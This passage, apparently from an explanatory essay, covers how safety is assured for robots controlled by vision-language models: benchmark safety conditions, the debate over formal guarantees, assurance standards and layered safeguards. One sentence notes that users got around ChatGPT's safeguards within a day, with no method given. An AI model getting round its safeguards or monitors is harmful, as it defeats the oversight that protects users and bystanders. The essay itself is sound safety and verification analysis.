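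No vision-language model took part in the scoring, so the questions about misses, attacks and correlated errors do not arise. However, Fan and colleagues define "safety" as compliance with the applicable conditions, not as certified physical safety, and they use the 15° tilt limit as a proxy for spilling. A cup 8 cm wide can spill within that limit, at about 14° if the water is 1 cm below the rim and at about 7° if it is 0.5 cm below. An empty cup tilted to 16° fails the check even though it cannot spill.

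The results also depend on the thresholds. The policies' safety ranking stayed fairly stable under most moderate changes, but halving the force limit changed it considerably. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a condition. Exact measurements cannot determine whether the task is impossible within the limits or the limits are wrong for the task.

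In the cup and laptop example, *SafeVLA-Bench* would detect a cup that tilts too far or an arm that pushes the laptop, but it would pass an arm that carries a full, upright cup straight across the keyboard. Fan and colleagues list actual spills, heat damage and closeness to people among the hazards their conditions do not cover. OopsieVerse, another benchmark they describe, comes closer because it simulates damage from liquids and tracks each object's condition on a scale from 0 to 100. But somebody has to set its damage parameters by hand for each object, and a near miss causes no damage for it to measure.

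A programmer could add "no open liquid above electronics" to a simulator as an exact condition by labeling which objects hold liquid and which are electronic. That works for a few dozen known tasks, but objects in a real office have no such labels. Exact conditions and vision-language judges are most useful together. Developers can run a judge on the same simulated recordings, count its misses against the simulator's record, and then use the judge alone only for rules that the simulator cannot express. The miss rate on tilted cups would not carry over to other rules, but a judge that fails on tilted cups probably does not deserve trust on harder rules.

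Labels from the simulator can also improve a policy. Fan and colleagues trained one tabletop policy to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones, and the share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. Both runs in each training pair had completed the task, so the policy could not have learned this preference from an ordinary success signal.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

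Researchers disagree more broadly about how much can be proved about the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a highly capable or safety-critical AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They argue that tests alone are too weak, because an adversary may find failures that the testers missed. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

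The proposal does not require one kind of specification. It places them on a scale from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would give if developers implemented it successfully:

| Level | Specification | Corresponding design |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | A robot constitution |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | *SafeVLA-Bench*'s limits on force and tilt |
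| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some terms | A temporal formula with a model predicate |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want | None |

The designs in the right-hand column are not from the paper. Logic with neural terms ranks above hand-written rules, even though its terms are less reliable, because the scale ranks each design on the condition that it is "implemented successfully". For logic with neural terms, that condition includes the network grounding terms such as "open liquid" correctly. If it does, the formula can protect the laptop, which a tilt limit cannot do. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate when a strong planner optimises against it.

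Verifiers are rated on a separate scale from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, standardised testing is at level 2, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. A proof about a formula with a neural term could therefore have a very strong verifier but a much weaker specification, in which case quoting only the verifier's level would make the result look stronger than it is.

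Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. His main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its onboard software would not fail through certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk. He expects formal methods to keep improving cars and drones, but only through guarantees about approximate models over short periods.

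Two of Dickson's other objections apply directly to a vision-language judge. The first is that a world model needs accurate data about the starting conditions, which for the arm include whether the mug is full. The second is that a proof has to be about the machine that is running. Dickson notes that someone using an AI product over the internet cannot check that a proof matches the system at the other end. If the arm sends its pictures to a model on a company's servers, the company could replace the model, and nobody at the office would know that the old evidence no longer applied.

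One reader commented that Dickson had attacked stronger claims than the paper makes. For instance, Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a whole human body, whereas the paper suggests machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Like the rule about desks, this narrower claim replaces a term nobody can define formally, in this case "harmful", with a list.

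Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, concedes that no model of the world is perfect but argues that it only needs to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without being exact. She also proposes runtime monitors that switch to a backup when observations don't match the model. A critic in the comments doubts that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and informative enough to be useful, and argues that developers with a real guarantee would have no reason to plan for runtime monitoring. The second objection is weak, because engineers have good reason to monitor the condition on which a guarantee depends, but the first is harder to answer.

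The arm's filter can allow for a 2 cm error in the laptop's position by adding 2 cm to the forbidden region, but no such margin covers a wrong label. A cautious filter could treat every object as electronics unless the model confidently labels it as something else, but this is sound only if the model is never confidently wrong. Treating every object as electronics regardless is sound without any model, but then the arm can hold nothing above a desk. Ammann likewise recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids, and considers it less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do. Driving past a pedestrian at the kerb is one such problem.

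Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the system's model of the world is fundamentally wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists guaranteed safety as a research direction, but allows guarantees to be probabilistic or to cover only some modules. For a robot, that could mean a proof for the motion filter and a measured error rate for the judge.

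The largest practical test of the idea has also changed focus. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, began a programme under Dalrymple that originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. ARIA now expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA (2025) gives faster feedback in information technology as one reason, so the change doesn't imply that physical guarantees are impossible. Still, engineers can define the states of programs and circuits exactly, which they cannot do for a predicate such as "about to cross". Even a sceptic such as Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours verified software, though not as a substitute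 for other safety work.

### What assurance standards ask for

Companies that sell automated vehicles usually present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the evidence for it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles published in 2020, specifies what a safety case should cover. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard covers the validation of machine-learning functions but has no pass-or-fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. A developer who uses a vision-language judge can therefore follow UL 4600 while claiming very little, as long as the safety case makes this explicit.

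The standard is useful here because it makes assumptions explicit and keeps them under review. Slides on UL 4600 by Edge Case Research (2020) describe safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken after deployment to show whether the vehicle behaves safely and whether the safety case's assumptions are true. For a car with a learned judge, one indicator could be the monthly rate of misses that people find in a random sample of scenes the judge passed. If it rises above the rate in the safety case, the grounding assumption has failed and the claim has to change.

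The international standard ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, as is usually the case when a model misreads a pedestrian. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers those two standards insufficient for highly automated vehicles and adds the two in its title. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the same family of standards to AI components in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues for combining these kinds of analysis, because weak perception can cause dangerous behaviour even in components that ISO 26262 exempts from special safety requirements. A judge that can only add stops could still cause a collision by stopping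 the vehicle unnecessarily, although a developer might seek that exemption for it.

A safety case also has to connect the requirement for the whole system to a requirement for the judge. Suppose a company wants the arm to carry open liquid above electronics in at most one trip in 10,000, and without a judge it would do so in one trip in 20. The judge may then miss at most 0.2% of the dangerous trips. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 dangerous trips without a miss. Since one trip in 20 is dangerous, collecting them takes about 30,000 ordinary trips, as many as testing the whole system directly would take. The company saves time only if it stages the dangerous trips, and it then has to argue that staged trips resemble real ones.

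Robot developers tend to rely on several layers of protection instead of one strong claim. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice should cover holes in the others. For the arm, the layers might be a judge that rejects dangerous plans, a limit on speed and tilt, and a house rule that cups have lids. As with several judges, the layers help most when their failures are unrelated. Google DeepMind says the feature that stops a robot when a person comes near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory that needs a rated stop must still install a certified device such as a safety laser scanner, which can check only geometric conditions.
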